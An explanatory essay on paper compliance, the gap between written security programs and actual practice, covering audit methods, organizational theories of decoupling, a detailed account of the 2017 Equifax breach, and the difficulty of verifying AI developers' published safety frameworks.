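# Paper compliance: the gap between written security programs and practice, and how to verify AI developers' safety commitments

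## What paper compliance means and how security programs are checked

Paper compliance means that an organization has the documents a rule or promise calls for but does not do what they describe. For example, a company may have a policy that requires staff to install critical software patches within 48 hours, yet have a server that nobody has patched for months. In information security, these documents form a written security program, which sets out the policies, duties and controls an organization says it uses to protect its data and systems. Regulators require such programs, large customers ask about them before signing contracts, and accounting and certification firms charge fees to examine them. Developers of advanced AI models now publish comparable documents about the dangers of their models.

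### From policy to check

Patching shows how a security program is supposed to work. The policy requires staff to install patches by a deadline. A control is the measure that fulfils this duty. Here, someone receives the warning about a flaw, finds the machines that run the affected software, installs the patch and confirms that the installation worked. This work leaves records, such as a closed ticket or a scanner's log. Someone who did not do the work then checks the records, or the machines, against the policy.

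Each link can fail. A policy of patching "in a timely manner" sets no deadline for a checker to test against. A control fails if managers order a patch and nobody confirms that the responsible employees installed it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, alleged this in 2019 about the credit bureau Equifax, which settled the case. Records can mislead if an administrator closes the wrong ticket or a scanner misses part of the network. The check itself can fail because checkers usually draw their sample from an inventory, a list of systems or events that the company supplies. A server missing from the inventory gets no patch and no ticket, and it can't be sampled, so every record the checker sees may be in order while the server remains unpatched.

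### Two gaps, and two kinds of effectiveness

Sociologists who study organizations call the gap between a formal policy and its implementation or results "decoupling." *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms. In a policy-practice gap, the organization carries out a stated control only partly or not at all, as with the unpatched server. In a means-ends gap, the organization carries out the control, but this does not reduce the risk it was meant to address. For example, a company may require all employees to change their passwords every 90 days, and they may all do so. If most of them just add one to the number at the end, a thief with an old password can guess the new one.

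Bromley and Powell argue that the means-ends gap is more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, and that the usual focus on unkept policies has obscured it. Their article reviews research on organizations in general and does not count security programs, so the claim that the means-ends gap is more common remains a hypothesis for security. Still, an auditor who only compares practice with policy will miss a means-ends gap, catching the unpatched server but passing the company with the predictable passwords.

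Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, defines both in *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it operates as designed and the people operating it have that authority and competence. Security assessors use the same distinction.

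A rule might require administrators to disable a departing worker's account within a day of notice from the personnel office. If that office deals only with employees, the rule has a failure of design, because nobody sends notice when a contractor leaves and the account stays open however prompt the administrators are. If notices do go out for everyone, there can still be a failure of operation, such as when an auditor checks 25 departures and finds that administrators acted a week late in nine of them.

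A failure of operation is the same as a policy-practice gap. Design effectiveness corresponds less closely to the means-ends gap, because an auditor judges design largely by reasoning about what the control would do. A control can therefore look sound and satisfy every criterion in a standard without reducing the risk.

The PCAOB standard also ranks kinds of evidence from least to most persuasive: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control independently. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Tests that cover a longer period provide more evidence, and auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. A control can be effective despite some deviations. Auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works.

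### Kinds of check, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is self-attestation, an organization's own statement that it complies. The organization chooses the scope and pays the small cost, and no outsider examines anything. Customers receive many such statements, as lists of controls or answers to frequently asked questions. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) pointed out that no defined criteria establish what an adequate description contains, and that companies measure their controls by different standards. A legal duty can add penalties for false statements. The FTC's settlement with Equifax requires the board of directors or one of its committees to certify every year that the company has complied, though this is still self-attestation.

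In a document review, an outsider reads the company's policies. If the outsider is a customer or regulator, they can choose the questions and usually pay for the review, but the company mostly decides which documents to hand over. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, quotes a security specialist's example of what such a review leaves out: a reviewer checks whether the organization has a strong password policy, while a tester tries to set up an account with a weak password. A document review can expose a missing or badly designed control, but it will not catch one that exists only in the document.

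In an attestation, an outside assessor, often an accounting firm, examines the security program and reports on it. The company first makes a written statement, called a management assertion, such as that its controls protect customers' data. The assessor gives an opinion on the assertion after examining whatever evidence bears on it. Because the company drafts the assertion, it largely sets the scope of the examination. It also usually chooses and pays the assessor.

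Gray objects that this can become circular, because the assessor certifies the program on the strength of management's own assertion that it is reasonable. Gray adds that the FTC's privacy cases have usually come from problems that companies overlooked or did not adequately disclose, and an examination that starts from what management already believes will seldom find those. Another specialist in Gray's paper, writing about security certification, compares the certified company to an athlete who gets to "design their own high-jump bar." The comparison fits the choice of scope and criteria well but the testing less well, because an assessor doing an attestation is still free to test rigorously. An attestation's value depends on which tests the assessor ran, and readers often cannot see them.

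SOC 2 reports, the best-known security attestations, address part of this problem. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created. Accountants evaluate the controls over customer data at service organizations, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, for the benefit of those organizations' customers (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). The AICPA supplies common criteria in five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

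A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. For the 48-hour rule, the auditor would assess whether the procedure could work as written. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period. The auditor might sample critical patches from that period and check when administrators installed each one. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report must also describe the auditor's tests and their results, which lets a reader judge how thorough the tests were.

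Management still has considerable control. It hires and pays the auditor, and it chooses which services and which of the five areas the report covers, whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, and how long a period a Type 2 report spans. As of 2011, there was no generally accepted minimum period, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA's comparison shows that management may also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description. Only the company and other suitably informed parties, such as customers and regulators, may use the report, so the public seldom sees one.

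The accounting profession has doubts about how well some firms perform SOC 2 examinations. Software vendors now sell platforms for these examinations, and some refer their clients to auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that an auditor's independence comes into question if the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline or the platform promises clients a favorable outcome. An AICPA vice president said in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely too heavily on such platforms and do not apply the professional judgment that the standards require. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

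ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the processes an organization uses to identify its security risks, select controls and review how they work. The organization defines which parts of its business the system covers. It then chooses an accredited certifier, as NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* advises, and pays for the audit. NSF is itself an accredited certifier.

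TÜV NORD CERT's *Description of the Certification Procedure* (2022) describes how a German certifier audits its clients. In Stage 1 the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the client is ready. In Stage 2 they question employees, examine records and visit parts of the organization to compare practice with the documents. They follow a plan agreed with the client in advance. The client must correct any failings before it gets a certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit must approve the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between. At a company with many sites, the auditors may visit only a sample of them.

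It is debatable whether ISO certification is a stronger check than a SOC 2 Type 2 report. An ISO certifier comes back every year and answers to an accreditation body, but only the Type 2 report shows customers what the auditors tested.

Direct testing examines the system itself. A tester scans the network for unpatched machines, tries weak passwords, or attempts, with permission, to break in. This corresponds to performing the control again, which is at the top of the PCAOB's ranking. The company usually pays for the test and excludes some systems, though a regulator or customer can also commission one, and anyone who scans the company's internet-facing machines can find a server missing from its inventory. Direct testing is also the check best able to expose a means-ends gap, because a break-in can succeed even if the company follows all its policies. But a test covers only the time when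 it is run, so a clean scan in March is poor evidence of how the company will handle a flaw discovered in June.

### How the Federal Trade Commission acts

The FTC can bring a case over poor security on several grounds. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, so a company that lacks the safeguards its privacy policy promises may have deceived its customers. The Act also prohibits unfair practices, even when the company has broken no promise. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by countervailing benefits. Financial institutions must also follow the Safeguards Rule, which requires them to develop, implement and maintain a comprehensive security program. Because they must implement the program, written policies alone do not satisfy the rule.

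Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to stated duties, often for 20 years. Equifax's settlement requires an outside assessment every two years, by an assessor the FTC may approve or reject. The assessor must sample independently, interview employees and specify the evidence behind each conclusion. An order also makes a later failure more expensive. Gray explains that in a first privacy case under the FTC Act, a company almost never pays money if consumers had no direct out-of-pocket loss. If the company then violates an administrative order, the Department of Justice can seek civil penalties without evidence of harm to consumers.

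### What an AI developer's safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for testing for and handling severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework a responsible scaling policy, and OpenAI calls its own a preparedness framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks typically describe how the company identifies and assesses risks, which capabilities or risk levels trigger further action, what protective measures follow, when the company would pause, and who decides.

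An AI developer's written safety commitments closely resemble a written security program. The company writes the document, sets its own thresholds and specifies its own controls, and outsiders then use the document to judge the company. Lawmakers have also begun to attach duties to these documents, through the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53.

Both gaps can exist here too. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks as written, which amounts to a document review. They acknowledge that a developer with careful but unpublished practices could score below one that publishes detailed promises and breaks them, and they write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could define a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities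 and honor it, but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Safety frameworks are harder to check than security programs because some of their most important controls may never have been used. A patching rule applies every few days, so an assessor has hundreds of records to sample. A developer's promise to pause applies only once a model crosses a threshold that the developer cannot yet protect against. If that hasn't happened, an assessor can judge the promise's design but has no record of its operation to test. Many frameworks also make the design vague by using phrases such as "may consider" for their most important steps, which lets a developer keep its promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

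## Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

A company that leaves a server unpatched for months despite its own 48-hour rule may have written the rule for show, lost track of the server, lacked the staff to patch it, or lied. The remedy depends on the reason. A larger fine may persuade a company that skips patches to save money, but it won't help one that doesn't know the server exists. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same company. Each implies something an outsider could in principle observe.

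### Rules adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to. A safety department or a personnel program marks an organization as modern and responsible. It can make loans and donations easier to get and help ward off claims of negligence, whether or not it improves the work. Meyer and Rowan call this adoption ceremonial.

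General rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. If managers enforced all of them and inspected the results, they would mainly produce a public record of failures. So they keep the rules separate from the work. This separation is the original meaning of "decoupling". Staff settle practical problems informally, goals become vague, and managers avoid collecting data on results. The article gives the example of hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate, often by accepting credentials at face value.

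Meyer and Rowan do not consider any of this fraud. People inside the organization mostly assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and many work hard to make that true.

Organizations should be most likely to adopt rules for appearance where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate. Security is closer to schooling, because a customer cannot tell from using a service whether its servers are patched, and a company with poor security may go years without a breach. If concern for appearance explains paper compliance, companies in the same industry should have similar written programs but differ widely in what they do.

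In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and many announced programs to buy back their own stock. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed these programs over six years and found that some firms carried them out, while at others the plans stayed largely symbolic. The study shows that companies under similar pressure can adopt the same policy and treat it very differently. It does not by itself show whether the symbolic programs were ceremonial or deceptive, because some executives may never have intended to buy the stock. Researchers have since applied the distinction between symbolic and real adoption to data breaches at hospitals.

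### Rules that are followed without effect

Bromley and Powell argue that organizations now face more outside pressure to follow their own policies than they did in the environment Meyer and Rowan described. More organizations therefore follow them, even where nobody can tell whether the prescribed activity works. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* lists three consequences of this means-ends gap: more complex internal structures, endless reform, and the diversion of resources from the organization's core goals. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which put substantial effort into a system for monitoring and remedying child labor.

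Stricter inspection should reduce breaches if the problem is ceremony, because companies would have to perform the sound controls they now skip. If the main problem is a means-ends gap, companies would perform more controls but have about as many breaches as before.

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) raises a similar doubt about audits. It traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argues that these demands exceed what audits can deliver. Meanwhile, organizations reshape their work to make it auditable. According to *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), Power's sign of decoupling is that an organization sets up units specifically to handle the external audit, such as audit committees and audit officers. These units do real work, but the rest of the organization may carry on as before.

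Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to minimize inspection or turn it into a formality. Power's account helps explain why inspections can still multiply while producing little information. To test Power's account, a researcher could compare the controls that auditors examine with equally important ones that they don't. If the audit is a ritual, staff will perform the examined controls well, perhaps with a burst of activity just before the auditors arrive, and neglect the others. If the audit fairly represents the whole program, results on the examined controls should predict results on the rest.

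### Structural secrecy and gradual drift

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because of a failure in the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch and consistently followed it. She had begun studying the accident in the belief that "amoral, calculating managers" had broken the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

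Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how the procedure could fail for years. Engineers found erosion on the O-rings after some flights. Often the next flight came back with less damage or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. When the damage kept recurring, they began to see it as a normal part of flying, and each safe return strengthened that belief. Project groups passed their conclusions up through a four-level review that was formal, adversarial and open to all. But the senior reviewers depended on those same groups for data and analysis, so they approved the conclusions they were supposed to test.

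Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's structure, and its overseers' dependence on other people's information, kept the overseers from seeing how serious the O-ring problem was. No individual had to conceal anything. People at NASA knew that the O-rings eroded, but they had come to define the erosion as an acceptable risk.

The same thing can happen with patching. A team gets a one-week exception for a fragile server, nothing goes wrong, and the team keeps renewing it until nobody thinks of it as an exception. The security director sees a monthly summary showing that 98% of machines comply, and has no reason to ask about the rest.

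NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to interrupt the drift because they relied on NASA for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was more independent but inspected infrequently. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety offices at its centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating foam debris from the fuel tank as acceptable. The safety office is a better example of paper compliance than the Challenger launch decision, in which people largely followed their rules.

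Omissions from an organization's reports could help distinguish structural secrecy from ceremony. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, points out that structural secrecy should produce patchy omissions, because people leave out whatever falls outside their attention, whether it is flattering or not. Under ceremony, unfavorable facts should be missing more often than favorable ones. Zhu found the second pattern in AI developers' accounts of changes to their safety frameworks.

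Drift can also produce omissions that lean one way, which makes the test less reliable than it looks. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes how NASA won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would essentially pay its own way. The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved, so delay was out of the question unless data clearly showed a serious threat to the flight. Under that pressure, honest engineers have less reason to investigate a reassuring result further than an alarming one. Omissions that lean one way are therefore evidence against pure inattention, but they do not rule out structural secrecy combined with a tight schedule.

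### Lack of capacity

Some organizations adopt rules they would follow if they could. Bromley, Hwang and Powell interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic plans. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Funders often require one, but about half of the nonprofits had annual budgets below $200,000, and some nonprofits lack the skills to put a plan into practice. Bromley and colleagues attribute purely symbolic adoption to a lack of either will or capacity. Outsiders may be unable to tell which is missing, since in both cases there is a document but no activity.

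An outsider could distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of will by watching which controls a company neglects and whether that changes with its resources. A company that lacks capacity should perform more of its controls after it hires skilled staff, even if nobody inspects it more often, and its lapses should cluster in the controls that are hardest to perform. A company that lacks the will should instead neglect the controls that outsiders are least likely to see.

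Scarcity alone does not determine whether an organization operates safely, though. Vaughan compares NASA with the US air traffic control system, which has also been short of government money for decades but has operated safely. The comparison does not isolate the effect of funding, because controllers handle standardized airplanes while the shuttle was experimental.

### Deliberate deception

Executives may also publish a program knowing that their staff do not follow it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with the rest, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned, so finding a gap is weak evidence of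 bad faith.

Deception and ceremony both lead a company to hide unfavorable facts, so Zhu's test cannot distinguish them. A better indicator is what people inside the company know. A company that deceives outsiders about the state of its servers must have some idea of what that state is, so investigators should find internal messages that contradict its public statements, or invented records, such as a ticket marking a patch as installed before the vendor released it. If the company's program is ceremonial, they should more often find that nobody measured the state of the servers. Executives who suspect a problem and deliberately avoid asking about it fall in between. Outsiders rarely see this evidence unless a lawsuit or government investigation forces the company to hand it over.

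### A simple model of deterrence

Legal scholars and economists often start from incentives instead. Arlen (2022), in *Battle for Our Souls*, argues that governments must adopt liability rules that effectively deter corporate misconduct, and cites research by Eugene Soltes that found frequent violations at three "average" public companies. A simple model shows what deterrence requires. Let *c* be the cost of performing a control, *a* the chance that someone checks, *d* the chance that the check detects a lapse, and *L* the company's loss if it is caught. A company motivated only by cost performs the control when

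*c* < *a* × *d* × *L*

Suppose the control costs $2 million a year, the chance of a check is 0.5, and the loss if caught is $10 million. If the check detects a lapse with probability 0.2, the expected loss from skipping the control is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1 million, which is less than the control costs, so skipping it pays. If the probability of detection rises to 0.6, the expected loss is $3 million and skipping no longer pays. The break-even probability of detection is 0.4.

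More frequent checks cannot always make up for weak ones. If a check has a 0.2 chance of detecting noncompliance, then even when a check is certain to happen (*a* = 1), the expected loss is only $2 million, which equals the cost of the control.

The company may also be able to lower *d*. If spending $200,000 to tidy its records cuts the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.1, its expected loss falls to $500,000. Faking then costs $700,000 in total, compared with $2 million for doing the work. This tactic can work against a check that relies on the company's own records, but not against a scan of its servers.

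The model leaves out the company's own losses from a breach, which give the company a reason to perform useful controls even if nobody checks. It treats the company as a single person, although the manager who saves money by skipping a control may have left by the time the fine arrives. It also counts any performed control as a success, including one that reduces no risk. Its largest omission is lapses that nobody chose. NASA's engineers were not weighing their chances of being caught, and an administrator who doesn't know that a server exists cannot decide to neglect it. A higher penalty reduces such lapses only if it prompts the company to look for what it has missed.

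### Whether symbolic rules become real

A rule adopted for show may still change the organization that adopts it. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who commit to the official picture often also commit to making things work in practice. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that an audit trail both produces accounts that an auditor can check and shapes the dispositions of the people in the organization. In security, a compliance officer hired to reassure customers has an official position and a reason to ask why a server is unpatched. Customers and regulators can also quote the written rule back to the company.

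The effect may not be good for security. Bromley and colleagues note that employees can adopt the values of auditing and keep supplying the information it requires even when doing so hurts performance.

There is little direct evidence on how often organizations begin to follow rules they had adopted only on paper. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018), in *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*, call this process recoupling and write that little is known about it, or about regulators' ability to discover decoupling. Desai (2026) examined community policing at law enforcement agencies across the United States and found that agencies that already used the practices more often were more likely to write formal policies. The link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures. A written policy can therefore record an existing practice, but this finding does not show that organizations come to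 follow policies they had ignored. To test that, researchers would have to find organizations that adopted a rule without the practice, measure what they did over several years, and compare them with similar organizations that never adopted the rule.

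## The Equifax breach and two competitors that received the same warning

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which compile records of people's borrowing and repayment and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. Between May and July 2017, intruders stole the names and birth dates of about 147 million people from its databases, along with most of their Social Security numbers. They got in through a flaw in widely used web software. The software's makers had released a patch in March, and Equifax's written policy required staff to install such patches within 48 hours.

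The fullest public account of the breach is *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 45,000 pages of documents from Equifax and its two largest competitors, TransUnion and Experian, and interviewed the Equifax managers who ran security and technology.

### The policy and the 2015 audit

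Equifax had no standalone patching policy until its chief security officer introduced one in April 2015. The version in force two years later gave staff 48 hours to install a critical patch, 30 days for a high-risk one, 90 days for a medium-risk one and up to a year for the rest. Staff could replace any of these deadlines with a "timeframe agreed with Security." A late patch therefore broke the policy only if the security team had not agreed to the delay, so anyone checking compliance would need a record of those agreements.

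In October 2015 Equifax's internal auditors reported more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities rated medium or worse, most of them over 90 days old. About 1,000 were on systems that outsiders could reach from the internet. Equifax had no complete inventory of its hardware and software, and it relied on what the auditors called an "honor system" to confirm that staff had installed patches. The policy itself was also weak, because it allowed 30 days to install a high-risk patch even on a critical server.

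The auditors concluded that the patching controls were "not adequately designed." This is more serious than a finding that patches were late, because staff cannot meet a 48-hour deadline if nobody knows which machines it applies to.

In response, management promised automated tools by the end of 2016 and an inventory by June 30, 2017, but it missed both dates. The intruders got in seven weeks before the inventory was due.

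Equifax never did a follow-up audit to check whether it had met the deadlines for these promises. Its former security chief told the Subcommittee that there had been direct follow-up, and the company said it had taken steps to fix the vulnerabilities, citing documents such as draft wording for a risk presentation. But it confirmed that its auditors had not formally re-examined patching.

In February 2017 a compliance analyst in Canada proposed a project that would, among other things, make sure staff across Equifax followed the patching policy. The company never formally adopted the project, but said its technology and security departments were already working on some of the same problems.

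### The alert

On March 8, 2017, US-CERT, the federal team that warns organizations about computer security threats, published an alert about a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The flaw let an attacker take control of a server remotely, and it received the highest possible severity score. Instructions for exploiting it had been online since before the patch came out.

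The next day Equifax's threat team emailed the alert to more than 400 employees, telling those responsible for the software to patch it within 48 hours. The email did not go to the developer who knew that Struts ran on the company's online dispute portal, where consumers challenge errors in their credit reports. A senior manager above the developer received it but did not pass it on. Equifax also expected developers to subscribe to software makers' security notices, but this developer had not subscribed to Apache's.

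Richard Smith, the chief executive at the time, told Congress that the breach happened largely because an employee had not forwarded that email, according to Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018). That explanation puts too much blame on one person. Equifax told the Subcommittee that managers find it difficult to make sure their staff receive the right alerts. A procedure that depends on a manager forwarding an email will fail whenever that manager is busy or away. A checker could have found the weakness well before March by picking ten applications and asking whether someone responsible for each was on the list. Equifax added application owners to the list after the breach.

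Only one of the 400 recipients replied, an employee in Spain who asked whether his office's versions of Struts were vulnerable. They were not vulnerable to this flaw, but they were so old that Apache no longer supported them, and they had other flaws that nobody had fixed for years. The FTC alleged that Equifax did not follow up on the warning. Requiring each application owner to answer "patched" or "not affected" would have shown that nobody had answered for the portal, but only if Equifax had a reliable list of owners, and its list was ambiguous and out of date.

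The threat team raised Struts again at its monthly meeting on March 16. Attendance was optional, and none of the five senior security managers the Subcommittee interviewed could recall being there. The April slides mentioned Struts but no longer told staff to upgrade. Flaws did not carry over from one month's slides to the next, even if they remained unfixed. The slides would have shown a reviewer that Equifax held its meetings and discussed the right flaw, but not whether anyone had fixed it.

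The 48-hour rule had some effect in practice. The threat team's former director said staff "were typically pretty good" at patching within 48 hours when his team sent a special alert like this one. If he was right, the rule worked when the alert reached someone who knew what to patch.

### The scans that found nothing

Equifax's security team was supposed to confirm patches by scanning the network. It used commercial tools to scan for vulnerable versions of Struts more than once and found none. Equifax's deputy security chief later explained that the scanner had not searched the subdirectory that held Struts. The FTC alleged that Equifax had configured the scanner improperly. TransUnion's security chief told the Subcommittee that standard scanners were widely known to have trouble detecting Struts in 2017. That makes Equifax's failure look more ordinary, but it also means the company had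 reason to distrust a clean result.

When a scan found nothing, the security team assumed that someone had installed the patch or that the flaw had never been there. The former security chief said she believed the technology department had patched Struts because the scans came back clean. But a scan also comes back clean when the scanner misses the vulnerable software. With an inventory, the team would have known that the portal ran Struts and could have inspected it directly. The team could also have tested the scanner on a machine with a vulnerable copy of Struts in the same kind of subdirectory.

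Direct testing did harm here, because a faulty test gave people a reason to stop looking.

### The expired certificate

As a second defense, Equifax installed rules in its intrusion prevention system on March 14 to recognize and block attacks on Struts, and they stopped a significant number of attempts that day. But to decrypt and inspect encrypted traffic, the company needed a valid security certificate for each website, and the portal's had expired in November 2016. Until Equifax replaced it, the company could not read encrypted traffic passing through the portal, so the new rules presumably could not catch an attack in that traffic.

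The intruders entered on May 13. On the evening of July 29, staff installed 74 new certificates, including one for the portal, and immediately noticed suspicious traffic to an address in China, where Equifax did no business. They took the portal offline the next day. The intruders had been inside for 78 days, by the Subcommittee's count. Equifax patched Struts in August, nearly five months after the alert.

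Investigators disagree about when the certificate expired, but all their dates fall long before the intruders arrived. The Senate report implies that it had been out of date for eight months, the FTC alleged ten, and the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19. The former security chief did not recall that it had expired and thought the July certificate was new.

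The House investigators found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Equifax left the employee responsible for each application to manage its certificate. The company had begun to introduce tracking software, and in early 2017 its staff listed the expired certificates and started replacing them. They had replaced hundreds by the time they reached the portal's certificate.

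The expired certificate was probably the easiest of the failures to check, because a certificate contains its expiration date. A more thorough checker could have sent a harmless simulated attack to the portal over an encrypted connection and checked whether the monitoring team noticed.

Once inside, the intruders found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that opened further databases. The portal's system needed access to only three databases but could reach more than 40, according to *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Equifax told the Subcommittee that it had arranged its network this way for efficient operations. Complying fully with the patching rule would have closed the route these intruders took but left the databases just as exposed to anyone who found another way in.

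### Divided authority

The House report, written by the committee's Republican staff after a 14-month investigation, called the breach "entirely preventable." It blamed unclear lines of authority for a gap between writing technology policy and carrying it out. As Crowell & Moring explain, the security chief reported to the chief legal officer instead of the chief information officer, who ran the technology department. Security staff designed the rules, but the security chief had no direct authority over the technology staff who were supposed to implement them. The House staff also found that Equifax had turned down several internal requests for money to build an inventory.

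Equifax said it had only a few hours to review the report, had found "significant inaccuracies," and disagreed with many of the findings, according to Defense Daily's *House panel finds massive Equifax breach entirely preventable*.

The Senate interviews support the finding about authority. The former chief information officer said that verifying patches was the security team's job and that he didn't know whether the team tracked them. He called patching a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him. The security chief took clean scans to mean that his department had done its work.

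Equifax's security chief was independent of the technology department, but she could neither give orders to its staff nor reliably see what they had done. This does not mean that security should report to the technology department, since Vaughan's account of NASA shows the risks of making safety staff depend on the people they oversee.

Staff also had little to fear from missing a deadline. Many of Equifax's security policies mentioned consequences for violations, but the Subcommittee found no case in which the company had taken action against an employee for one.

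### The government's case

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 50 US states and territories. Up to $425 million was for consumers, $175 million went to states and territories, and $100 million was a civil penalty paid to the Bureau. The FTC had no legal power to seek its own civil penalty in this case.

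The FTC alleged unfair and deceptive practices and a violation of the Safeguards Rule. Equifax's privacy policy had promised "reasonable physical, technical and procedural safeguards," but the agency said the company lacked basic ones. According to the FTC, Equifax did not check whether its order to patch had been followed, separated its databases poorly, stored passwords in plain text and had weak intrusion detection. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested these allegations.

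The FTC alleged, among other failures, that Equifax had failed to "implement a policy" to ensure that staff patched vulnerabilities. Equifax had such a policy in writing, so the charge was that it hadn't put the policy into practice. In advice to other businesses, the FTC wrote that the 48-hour rule may have looked good, "but paper can't patch a critical software vulnerability."

### The staff who defended the response

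The Subcommittee asked current and former Equifax employees how well the company had responded to the alert. Most thought the security team had acted appropriately. The manager responsible for blocking attacks called the response "not only defensible but justifiable" and blamed a sophisticated adversary. A senior vice president said nothing in the company's policies was "egregiously wrong" and that Equifax was doing nothing drastically different from other companies. The former information chief said nobody had told him about the flaw and that he did not think the company could have done anything differently.

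Others were more critical. The threat team's former director called his team's process effective but said that "security wasn't first" before the breach. He gave the company's data security a C. A vice president gave it a B, saying that nothing in security deserves an A.

Sophistication does little to explain how the intruders got in. Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, told the Subcommittee that a person with little knowledge of computers could have exploited the flaw.

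The defense that Equifax was typical is harder to dismiss. About five critical vulnerabilities appeared each day in 2017, and Mandiant thought a company with an up-to-date inventory would ideally patch one within 72 hours. Equifax had promised to do so within 48 hours, even though it had no up-to-date inventory.

Many of these employees could also truthfully say they had done their part. The threat team had sent the alert, the countermeasures team had installed its rules, and the security team had run its scans. No one was responsible for determining whether the portal was safe. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

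It does not explain everything, because the 2015 audit had reported the missing inventory and the honor system to management. Lack of capacity may also have contributed. The threat team's former director said that a shortage of staff and technology prevented a repeatable patching process, though the former chief information officer said he was unaware of a staff shortage. The refusals to fund an inventory, if the House staff are right about them, suggest that Equifax chose to accept some of this shortage.

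The Senate report does not describe any message showing that managers knew about the flaw in the portal and hid it, but such a message may be missing from the record. Employees discussed the breach on an internal chat system, and Equifax did not start saving those chats until September 15, 2017, more than three weeks after its lawyers had ordered staff to preserve documents.

### TransUnion and Experian

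Equifax's competitors had looser written deadlines but knew more about their own systems, as the Senate report shows.

| | Equifax | TransUnion | Experian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most urgent patches | 48 hours, or as agreed with the security team | 7 days for emergency patches, 2 weeks to a month for critical ones | 15 to 30 days for critical flaws |
| Complete inventory | No | Yes | Yes |
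| Vulnerability scans | Monthly | Daily, with a full rescan every week | Daily for external networks |
| Tracking of certificates | Left to individual employees | By each development team, with scans for expired ones | Manual |
| Struts patched | August 2017 | Some within days, the last by August 2018 | US applications by October 2017 |

A customer comparing only the written deadlines would have ranked Equifax first. Neither competitor had a formal written policy on certificates either, but both tracked them.

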